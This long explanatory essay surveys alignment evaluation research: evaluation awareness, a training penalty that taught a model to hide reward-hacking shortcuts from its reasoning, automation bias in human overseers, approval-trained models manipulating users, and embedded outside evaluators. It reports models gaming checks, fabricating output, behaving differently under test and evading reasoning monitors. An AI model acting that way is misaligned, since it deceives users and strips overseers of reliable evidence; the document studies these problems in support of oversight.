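
Raters can't express some preferences because none of the replies they compare reflect them. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like a reply that mentions their faith, but if a model writes only secular replies for raters to compare, nobody can choose a religious one. On average, 15% of sets of four replies included one with traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues asked for four replies that represented diverse values, this rose to 60%.

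Developers can also stop looking for one answer that suits everybody. *PLURAL* (2026) describes about 500,000 artificial training examples, based on a survey of values and representing people in 20 countries. A total of 176 judges in India, Brazil and Japan found that models trained on these examples represented their national values better. But a national model may serve a religious user in a mostly secular country, or a secular user in a religious one, no better than a global model would.

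OpenAI has tried keeping people's disagreements alongside a summary of their views. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), about 1,000 people from 19 countries wrote and scored criteria for good answers to sensitive questions. The full version keeps criteria that conflict. When the question was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no moral or religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted the Islamic context. The short version keeps up to four popular criteria that don't conflict, and Hitzig and colleagues say it often reflects the biases of the dominant perspectives among their participants.

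OpenAI had already used the same study to review its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that participants agreed about 80% of the time with another model's reading of the document. They differed most over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI adopted some of the changes their answers suggested, postponed others and rejected the rest. In Coyne's terms, it treated the participants as evidence but kept the authority to decide which changes to make.

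## Do AI systems behave the same when they are tested?

Whatever goals a developer chooses for a model, someone has to check that the model follows them. Testers can't watch every conversation it will ever have, so they test it in a few hundred situations and assume that it will behave similarly in others like them. A driving examiner assumes the same when he passes a learner after forty minutes. If she keeps to the speed limit only when an examiner is in the car, he learns little about how she will drive alone, even if he observes her accurately during the test.

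Researchers call a model's ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. It causes much the same problem as a patient in a blinded trial guessing which treatment he is getting. A model may recognise a test without saying so or acting differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study by Nayan and colleagues which found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition vary independently in language models. "Recognise" here means only that a model's answers or internal workings distinguish tests from real use. It doesn't imply that the model is conscious.

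A model that thinks it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would, or worse because nothing in a simulation has real consequences, as a pilot might crash a flight simulator for fun. It may also deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous skills. So testers can't assume that their results make the model look only slightly better than it is.

### Which conversations are tests?

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well models recognise tests. They collected 746 transcripts of models, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, including publicly shared coding sessions. Twelve models acted as judges. Each read a transcript and answered up to five questions about it, such as whether it came from a benchmark or from someone with a real task. The transcript's score is the share of answers that identify it as a test, so four out of five gives 0.8.

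Li and colleagues summarise each judge's performance by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen test gets a higher score than a randomly chosen real conversation, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every test above every real conversation gives 1. Suppose a judge gives three tests scores of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.4, and two real conversations 0.6 and 0.2. The test has the higher score in five of the six possible pairings of a test with a real conversation, so the AUROC is 5 ÷ 6, or about 0.83.

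The twelve judges scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Each company's newest model in the study scored higher than its older ones. Scores rose from 0.76 to 0.89 for Anthropic's Claude models, from 0.76 to 0.87 for Google's models and from 0.78 to 0.83 for OpenAI's. Anthropic's lowest-scoring model is small and its highest-scoring model is large, so size may explain part of that increase. The study also covered 13 benchmarks, and three of the leading judges gave average scores above 0.83 for several of them. Companies have since released stronger models, which are probably better at this.

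These figures come from asking the models directly, and a question that mentions evaluation may make a judge suspicious of everything it reads. If that raises all the scores equally, their order and the AUROC stay the same. But if it raised only the score of the second real conversation in the example, from 0.2 to 0.6, that conversation would score higher than one of the tests and the AUROC would drop to 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67. Li and colleagues treat their results as an upper limit on what the models would notice unprompted, since a model that can't recognize a test when asked is unlikely to do so by itself. This assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has tested.

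### The effect of who wrote the transcript

Li and colleagues also found a fault in the measurement method. Earlier researchers had taken their examples of real use from whatever models people happened to be using. To test whether this mattered, Li and colleagues took real conversations involving six models and had each model judge all of them, with about 50 conversations for each pairing of judge and source model.

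Although every conversation was real, the model that wrote the replies accounted for 11.25% of the variance in the judges' scores for how much a conversation looked like a test. Every judge found conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, and these scored about 0.155 lower than the rest. If the real conversations come mostly from Claude, a judge will therefore more easily separate tests from real use, and will appear more aware of being tested than it would with another mixture. The effect was large enough to change the models' ranking.

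The effect remained even when the judge rewrote the last few replies in each conversation, up to nine messages back. The simplest solution is to take the real conversations from models in the same family as the judge. Nicolai gave astronomers similar advice about changing observers.

The choice of questions also affected the results. A fixed set, chosen because it worked well with one model, lowered another model's AUROC by up to 0.08, more than the whole gap between OpenAI's oldest and newest models in the study. On tasks from two benchmarks, one of them made up of realistic office work, GPT-5.4 almost never said "a test" when asked what had probably motivated the conversation, but said so about nine times out of ten when asked where the conversation came from. Both answers are reasonable, because a task copied from somebody's job has a practical purpose and also belongs to a benchmark.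 So "Does the model know this is a test?" may have no single answer, much as Johnson found that no single wording revealed PaLM's view of religion.

### Recognising a test without saying so

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and testers often measure awareness by counting how often this reasoning mentions a test. That count can be badly misleading. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, report a comparison by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, of two versions of Claude:

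| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified a test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned a test unprompted | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested about four fifths less often than the older model, which on its own would suggest that awareness had fallen. But it was more than three times as likely to identify a test when asked. The question itself may have prompted that answer, so the figures don't establish that Opus 4.6 recognised those tests while it was working on them.

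Researchers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, instead of asking it whether it is being tested. A linear probe is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights chosen to make the total high for one kind of text and low for another. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, tried this on six open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In each model, the best probe separated tests from real conversations with an AUROC above 0.7.

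At least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign that it was aware of being tested, and the probe hardly predicted which answers did. The correlation stayed below 0.19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. So few answers showed awareness that there was little for the probe to predict, and it may respond partly to the style of test questions, so these results don't prove that the models recognise tests without saying so.

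### Does awareness change behaviour?

The best evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test comes from experiments in which researchers alter a model's activations while it runs. They find a pattern associated with tests, then strengthen or weaken it and see whether the model acts differently. Li and colleagues report that Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and that the model's safety-related behaviour changed. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), Sahar Abdelnabi and Ahmed Salem found the same in several open-weight models, although the size and even the direction of the change varied between models. Tim Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, and by adjusting its activations they could make it behave during a test as it did with real users.

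Knecht and colleagues reached a less worrying result in 2026. Donnelly and colleagues describe inserting statements about a test into the reasoning of open-weight models, or removing them, and finding at most a small effect on the answers. Aranguri and Bloom had found that models that mention a test often behave more safely, but the requests themselves could explain this. A crude request for bomb-making instructions looks like a test and is also easy to refuse, so mentions and refusals would occur together even if neither caused the other.

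These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Knecht and colleagues changed what the models wrote, while the other experiments changed their activations. If a model can recognise a test without saying so, deleting a sentence that mentions the test may not remove that recognition. But altering activations may change more than awareness. When Heidari and colleagues altered one model's activations too strongly, it returned empty answers. It seems fairly clear that awareness can affect behaviour in some models, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how large the effect is in ordinary tests.

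The blog post *Where we are on evaluation awareness* calls this alignment's version of the observer effect. A thermometer placed in hot water also changes the temperature it measures, but its owner can calculate by how much. A tester could similarly correct for the effect of testing if she knew enough about the model. Suppose the model recognizes 80% of tests as tests and mistakes 20% of real conversations for tests. It deceives the user in 10% of the conversations it takes to be real, and never in those it takes to be tests. It would then deceive the user in 2% of tests and 8% of real conversations, so the tester would multiply the rate she measured by four.

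- In tests, it deceives in 0.2 × 10% = 2% of conversations.
- In real use, it deceives in 0.8 × 10% = 8% of conversations.

A tester who knew how often the model was suspicious in each setting could correct her result by multiplying it by four. If she doesn't know these rates, she can't tell how large the correction should be, or whether she needs one. The test is still useful, because a model that fails to recognise some tests will reveal some of its bad behaviour.

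At least one outside evaluator has declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned tests so often that the results would have been unreliable. Heidari and colleagues describe the case, which Anthropic disclosed in a 2026 document. The decision was sensible, but it relied on what the model wrote. If the model had recognised just as many tests but mentioned few of them, its results would have been no more reliable, and the evaluator would have had less reason to decline.

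### A penalty that hid the evidence

A model's written reasoning can also reveal when it takes a shortcut. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) asked models to complete a set of tasks that included summarising an article, but the article file was empty. The models had information that a program would check only whether every answer was there and in the right format. Claude 3.7 Sonnet looked at the checking program and made up a summary. Doing something that scores well but that neither the developers nor the users intended is called specification gaming or reward hacking.

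A developer who catches a model doing this in its reasoning may be tempted to penalise it. Google did so by accident in a training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), where a penalty for shortcuts was also sensitive to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't contribute to any product, according to a passage from Google's full safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

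During training, words about shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts rose in proportion to those signs, then for every 1,000 shortcuts at the start there were 1,260 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 112 to about 459.

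Suppose, for example, that an honest solution earns 6 points and a shortcut earns 10, with a penalty of 5 points if the reasoning mentions the shortcut.

| What the model does | Points |
|---|---|
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 5 |
| Solves the problem honestly | 6 |
| Takes the shortcut and doesn't mention it | 10 |

The developer wanted honesty to earn more points than cheating. Honesty does earn more than cheating openly, but cheating without disclosing it earns the most, so training strengthens that behavior. This can happen without the model planning to deceive anyone.

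Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning. The model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end of that run as at the beginning, which suggests that the penalty was why it stopped mentioning them in the other run. Kaplan describes a similar outcome in an earlier experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised a model whenever another model detected misbehaviour in its reasoning. The penalised model learned to misbehave while writing reasoning that looked innocent.

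So a developer can spoil an observation by training on it. Google gives the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Maskelyne could have made the same mistake at Greenwich by fining Kinnebrook for every late time, since Kinnebrook could have written down earlier times without seeing the stars cross the wires any sooner. The same caution applies to mentions of tests, because training a model to stop making them would remove the warning that led the outside evaluator to decline. Nobody has shown that such training is why Opus 4.6 mentioned tests less often than its predecessor.

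### What testers can do

To make tests more realistic, it helps to know what makes them look unrealistic. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended on the plausibility of the task rather than the realism of the scenario. If a tester invented a company with convincing names and months of emails, then asked the model to do something no company would ask of an assistant, more detail about the company wouldn't help.

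Realistic tests also take more work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues aimed for realism but kept some artificial multiple-choice tests because they were easy to run. The most important cases are probably the hardest to make plausible. An assistant rarely gets a chance to sabotage its own developer, so a test that offers one is bound to look unusual. Later models may also be trained on published descriptions of tests. Li and colleagues recommend that testers measure how recognisable each test is and report this alongside the results, which would at least help readers judge how far to trust them.

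Tests should also match real use in ways unrelated to evaluation awareness. Kaplan trained a small model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and then tested it for other kinds of bad behaviour, such as seeking resources it didn't need. When the model reasoned before answering, it behaved like one trained on good advice, even if three quarters of the advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, it behaved steadily worse as the share of harmful advice rose. He found no sign that evaluation awareness explained the difference. Businesses sometimes switch off reasoning to save money, so a tester who leaves it on may approve a model that behaves worse for those businesses' customers.

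An advantage of studying activations is that researchers don't have to ask the model anything. To find out whether this works, Donnelly and colleagues needed a model whose recognition of tests they could check. They trained an open-weight model on about 164,000 invented documents stating that models of its kind add a particular symbol to their answers whenever they believe they are being tested. Then they trained it to stop discussing tests in its reasoning. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the model mentioned a test question in its reasoning 17% of the time, half as often as before, but it added the symbol to nearly every answer.

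They then tried to predict the symbol from the model's activations, using ten linear probes and two more elaborate methods, none of which relied on knowing what the symbol meant. No method was consistently better than chance. The symbol is an imperfect label, because the model added it mostly to questions that looked like exam questions and hardly ever to harmful requests from safety benchmarks. The result is still discouraging, because exam questions ought to be an easy case.

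Activations may be more useful for experiments than for detection. If a tester weakens the activation pattern associated with tests and the model behaves worse, her original result was too favourable. If nothing changes, this is only partly reassuring, because she may have weakened the wrong pattern. Outside evaluators usually can't run this experiment on commercial models because they lack access to the activations. A developer who trained a model to satisfy a probe could also make the probe unreliable, just as Google's penalty made the written reasoning unreliable.

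Data from real use avoid the problem of making tests realistic. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* used automatic raters to look for several kinds of behaviour in models' reasoning and answers to 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from users of Google's AI Studio. But developers can't collect such data for a model that nobody has used yet, and by the time they find a serious problem, it may already have harmed someone. Some users also test models, for example by trying to get round their safeguards, so even real conversations can look like tests.

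The researchers warned that many of the cases their raters flagged were probably false alarms, which are hard to avoid when the behaviour is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 contains a serious deception, and an automatic rater catches all of these but also flags 1% of the harmless conversations. In 50,000 conversations, it would flag about 5 deceptions and 500 harmless conversations, and someone would have to read them all to find the deceptions.

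## Do human overseers stay independent of the AI they judge?

Someone who reads the conversations that an automatic rater flags has to judge each one herself, but she already knows the rater's verdict, and it may influence hers. Many plans for controlling AI rely on a person in this position, who sees what a system recommends and can reject it. She could have relative independence, which means freedom from one particular influence or source of error, even though she isn't causally separate from the system. Here it would mean that she doesn't repeat the AI's mistakes just because the AI made them.

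### What European law expects

The European Union's AI Act relies on human overseers for high-risk systems, which include software that screens job applicants or assesses borrowers. The European Commission's page *Article 14* gives the current wording of the rule, which requires providers to design these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' abilities and limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically, or too much, on what a system produces.

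Legislators knew that the AI might sway the people who check it, and their main remedy is to make those people aware of the risk. Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, but it doesn't say how often an overseer should catch a mistake or how to measure this.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. If each independently misses 30% of false matches, both will miss only 9%. But if the system's output misleads both in the same cases, they will still miss 30%.

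None of these requirements applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Its stated reasons include delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

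### Twelve pairs of applicants

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has tested whether human oversight prevents discrimination. In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe a three-stage experiment they ran in Italy and Germany in 2023.

1. They recruited 528 members of the public as "applicants". Each spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and also played a game in which they borrowed money and chose how much to repay.
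2. They trained AI models to predict from personal details who would do well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out gender and nationality.
3. They asked 1,411 professionals in personnel and banking to choose between applicants in 12 pairs. Of these, 460 decided alone, 474 had advice from a fair AI and 477 had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

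The researchers warned the professionals who used the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Article 14 is meant to provide this kind of warning, yet these professionals followed the generic AI as often as others followed the fair one. Without AI, the professionals favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, their preference for women disappeared, but their bias over nationality remained. With the generic AI, they discriminated against women and Italians.

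They didn't follow either AI very closely. Even when the AI's overall grade for one applicant was two steps higher than for the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always taking the AI's advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore call this algorithm aversion, a reluctance to follow a machine, rather than automation bias. But if a 55 to 45 split always favoured the same group, that group would get 100 more jobs than the other over 1,000 pairs.

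The professionals' own preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one, and the AI's bias added to theirs. So an overseer can disagree with a system often and still pass on its bias, because her disagreements may be unrelated to its errors.

In later interviews with 13 of the participants, some said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override an AI, and complained that nobody told them how their decisions had turned out.

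### Three out of five

Americans in a similar experiment followed a biased AI much more closely. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues gave 528 participants four minutes to choose three of five men to interview for a job. Two candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the version. These four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, and the researchers discarded any shortlist that included him, so every remaining shortlist had two candidates from one group and one from the other.

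The researchers generated the AI's recommendations themselves. They based the moderate bias on how three real language models ranked similar CVs, and made the severe bias as extreme as possible. The table gives their estimates for well-paid jobs.

| AI's advice | Advice that favoured White candidates | Shortlists with more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | – | 49% |
| Moderate bias towards White candidates | 74% | 75% |
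| Severe bias towards White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias towards the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias towards the other group | 0% | 9% |

When the AI was moderately biased, people reproduced its preferences almost exactly. Even those who called the recommendations poor were influenced by them. When the AI recommended only non-White candidates for a well-paid job, the share of their shortlists that had more White than non-White candidates was about 45 percentage points lower than without advice.

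In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Wilson said, "Unless bias is obvious, people were perfectly willing to accept the AI's biases." The figures are arguably worse than this quote suggests, since people mostly followed even an AI that always favoured one race. But each participant saw only one shortlist with severe bias, so none of them could have seen a pattern. An employer who compares several hundred decisions may notice it.

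The two experiments probably gave such different results because the participants faced different choices and incentives. The American participants chose between equally good candidates, so the AI's recommendation could settle a tie, and they earned the same whatever they chose. The European professionals chose between applicants who differed in several ways, and had a financial incentive to choose well. Neither figure is a general rate at which people follow AI.

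According to the University of Washington, 80% of organisations using AI hiring tools said in one survey that they don't reject applicants without human review. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* argues that requiring a human in the loop falls short because people can't adequately identify and correct an AI's bias. The evidence supports this for close decisions, where a rejected applicant would also find it hardest to prove discrimination.

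### When a second look helps

An overseer improves decisions only if she overrides bad advice more often than good advice. Suppose an AI gives good advice in 80 cases out of 100, and overriding bad advice always leads to a good decision, while overriding good advice always leads to a bad one. A reviewer who overrides 40% of the advice at random ends up with 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 good decisions. A second reviewer overrides half of the bad advice and 5% of the good. She intervenes 14 times instead of 40 and ends up with 10 + 76 = 86 good decisions.

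To judge an AI independently, an overseer usually has to know something that the AI doesn't. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in 2024. On average, people working with an AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, but they tended to do better than either alone when the people were stronger than the AI. In one experiment on identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In another, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. This is bad news for oversight, because overseers will have the advantage in fewer and fewer tasks as AI systems improve.

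Task difficulty also matters. Wilson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people were less likely to rely too much on AI when the task was easy, and in which explanations of the AI's advice helped more when the task was hard. As a possible remedy, they had some participants first take a test of unconscious associations between race and status, like those that employers use in bias training. These participants appeared to choose candidates who went against racial stereotypes up to 13% more often, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

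The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends monitoring outcomes continuously and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These proposals would address the complaint about missing feedback, though the experiment didn't test them.

Reviewers could also make a provisional choice before they see the AI's. The American participants chose evenly between groups when they had no advice, so their first choices would have been a useful baseline for measuring what the AI changed. But reviewers would then have to do the work that the employer bought the software to avoid.

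### Which preferences count?

The AI in these experiments gained nothing by influencing anyone, but a system trained to win people's approval can gain by changing what those people approve of. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* which preferences such a system should satisfy.

Researchers often describe an AI's task as a Markov decision process. At each step the system takes an action, and its current state and that action determine the probability of each possible next state. A fixed reward function scores each step, and the system learns a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the total score.

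Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, *θ*, which covers whatever affects her judgement, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Their model differs from the usual one in two ways:

- An action can change the person as well as the situation. The transition rule T(*s′*, *θ′* | *s*, *θ*, *a*) gives the probability of each new situation and each new cognitive state.
- There is a separate reward function R*θ*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) for each cognitive state, so the same step can get a high score from a person in one state and a low score from the same person in another.

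"Maximise the reward" is then an incomplete instruction, because somebody has to say which cognitive state should do the scoring.

In this example with invented numbers, Nina reviews an AI's work today and tomorrow. Each day it can give her a full report or a short, confident summary. She starts out careful. A summary makes her trusting the next day, while a full report leaves her careful. She scores a report 4 and a summary 1 when she is careful, but a report 2 and a summary 9 when she is trusting.

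| What the AI gives her | Total, scored as she feels each day | Total, scored by careful Nina | Total, scored by trusting Nina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, report | 4 + 4 = 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Report, summary | 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 | 11 |
| Summary, report | 1 + 2 = 3 | 5 | 11 |
| Summary, summary | 1 + 9 = 10 | 2 | 18 |

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose. One of them, real-time reward, scores each step by the person's preferences at that moment. Under this rule, the AI gives Nina two summaries, for a total score of 10. It accepts a low score today because this makes her easier to please tomorrow. Systems that recommend videos or articles work roughly this way if developers train them to maximise clicks over time.

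Another objective, initial reward, scores everything by the preferences Nina started with. She now gets two reports, for a total of 8. This looks safer, but if she had started out trusting, the AI would have given her summaries and kept her trusting, even if she would later have had good reason to change her mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. Initial reward can also lead a system to change someone for the worse. In one of their examples, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves this ambition encourages him until he becomes a poet, then keeps him writing even though he now hates it.

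A more cautious method allows the AI to act only if every version of the person would rate the result at least as highly as the result of the AI doing nothing. Suppose Nina would receive the full reports if the AI did nothing. Careful Nina rates them 8 and every other plan lower, so the AI may not switch to another plan. This protects her, but the same method would also stop a good teacher from teaching a pupil who didn't yet want to learn.

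The other five methods have similar faults, and Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious to be practical. Making the system plan less far ahead isn't a general solution either. In one of their examples, an AI can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Its first attempt loses it 100 points and each later one gains 100, so it breaks even after two steps and comes out ahead from the third. Planning less far ahead would prevent this, but would encourage clickbait, which gets immediate clicks by sacrificing the reader's later trust.

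We can't tell from the numbers whether Nina is wrong to trust the summaries. Two summaries may be exactly what she should get if she trusts them because she has checked fifty and found them accurate, but not if she trusts them because they sound confident. Carroll and colleagues make the same point by telling different stories about the same mathematics. Someone has to judge which changes of mind are legitimate, just as someone has to choose a rule for combining the ratings of people who disagree.

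They haven't ruled out that a ninth method could succeed. They also assume that the developer knows how each action would change a person, which nobody knows in practice. This makes their result more worrying, because the difficulty remains even with that knowledge. The cautious method is also harder to apply to AI that people use every day, because it is hard to say what they would have come to want without the AI.

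### Learning to win approval

Later experiments suggest that the problem also occurs beyond small examples. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained language models on positive feedback from simulated users, and the models learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving normally with the rest. A tester who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. Real people may be harder or easier to manipulate than the simulated users.

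The same year, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues gave human evaluators a few minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After the usual training on human feedback, the model was better at convincing the evaluators but no better at the tasks. The rate at which they accepted wrong answers rose by 24% for questions about a long text and by 18% for programming problems.

The training made wrong answers harder for these evaluators to recognise. It didn't work by changing their values, since they wanted correct answers throughout. In Nina's case, the AI might get a higher score either by hiding what she would object to or by changing what she wants. Better information would protect her if the AI hides things, but it might not if the AI changes what she wants.

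### Approvals, summaries and lost practice

Other influences build up over months and can arise without anyone training an AI to exert them. Suppose a coding agent, an AI that writes and runs programs by itself, asks its overseer for permission 200 times a day, and one request in 2,000 would do harm. If she approves everything, she is right 99.95% of the time, almost as often as a careful reviewer, but she lets through one harmful action every ten days on average.

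Her employer could test whether she is paying attention by planting harmful requests that have no real effect. If she stops 40 out of 50, her detection rate is 80%. Airports similarly insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of luggage. But she may learn to recognise the planted requests, as models learn to recognise tests.

Experience can make people careless, but it may also help them use their attention better. Anthropic reported in 2026 that new users of its coding agent let it work without asking for approval in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, possibly because they had stopped approving every step and instead stepped in when something looked wrong.

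An overseer who steps in only when something looks wrong depends on what she can see. Agents produce long records of their work, so she may read a summary that the agent wrote instead. If an honest run and a dishonest one lead to the same summary, she can't tell them apart. She can reduce this dependence by reading some full records, if she chooses them herself. Suppose 20 runs in 1,000 contain a problem that the summary leaves out, and she reads 5% of the records at random. On average she will read one of the 20, but there is about a 36% chance that she will read none. She also has to recognise the problem when she sees it.

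Overseeing an AI takes expertise, which people can lose when they stop practising. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on doctors in Poland who had begun to use AI to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced the technology and in 22.4% afterwards. The researchers compared two periods rather than assigning doctors at random, so differences in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. If AI did cause the drop, doctors can get worse within months at the task in which they are meant to catch the AI's mistakes.

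Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, think the danger is unstructured delegation, in which people hand over their judgement without deciding which parts to keep. They accept that people have always used tools such as writing to save mental effort, often without harm. But they argue that AI also weighs evidence and recommends conclusions, and that people who leave this to a machine may lose the ability to question it. They present no measurements to support this argument.

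They also conclude that developers can't make AI safe by constraining it as something external, because it is becoming part of how people think. This conclusion is too strong. A manager whose opinions are largely shaped by an AI can still refuse it access to the company's bank account, and the restriction works whatever she thinks of the AI. Her dependence matters more when she decides whether to lift the restriction.

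Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring such dependence by how far people's conclusions differ from an AI's suggestions under matched conditions. A hospital could get a related measure by having its doctors work without AI on randomly chosen days and comparing the results with those from other days. The doctors would also keep up their skills, but they might miss something in a patient that the AI would have found.

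## Can outside evaluators or other AI systems be the neutral party?

A hospital that wants to know how much its doctors depend on an AI can also ask someone who works for neither the hospital nor the AI's developer. Governments and AI companies hope outsiders can judge the most advanced models in the same way. But outsiders learn little about a model unless its developer gives them access, and they then depend on the developer's goodwill.

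### Evaluators inside the company

Outside evaluators have often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this is too late. First, a model may do serious harm while only the developer's staff are using it, for instance by tampering with its successor. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether the company monitors every use. Third, a model may recognise that it is being tested.

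On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving "employee-like" access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Its solution is to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

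EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks and computers at Anthropic and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. METR may publish its findings, and Anthropic says it has no veto. But Anthropic can require METR to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what falls into them. The company compares the evaluators to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee.

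OpenAI followed a month later with narrower terms. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each has an agreed task:

- Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of this work publicly an essential part of the agreement.
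- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it wants to know how well they capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside researchers "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's pilot as much more restrictive. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise, but calls the assessors credible and points out that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything.

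That last point also affects how long the evaluators can stay. Apollo Research's and Transluce's pilots run for a fixed time, and OpenAI does not have to renew them. Anthropic's commitment is also voluntary, so the company can presumably end it.

### Agreeing with the verdict, doubting the evidence

On 20 October METR published a review of part of Anthropic's latest risk report. In the report, Anthropic said that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment as of July 2026. METR's best guess was that this was true, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

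A bridge inspector might similarly doubt the engineer's calculations but agree that the bridge is safe because only cyclists use it, a verdict that would no longer hold if somebody drove a lorry across.

METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the published report, and these led it to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even an impartial evaluator who had read only the published report would have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

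In November METR published two more documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR opens the second document, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by explaining that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it wanted to keep confidential anything that could help other AI developers move faster.

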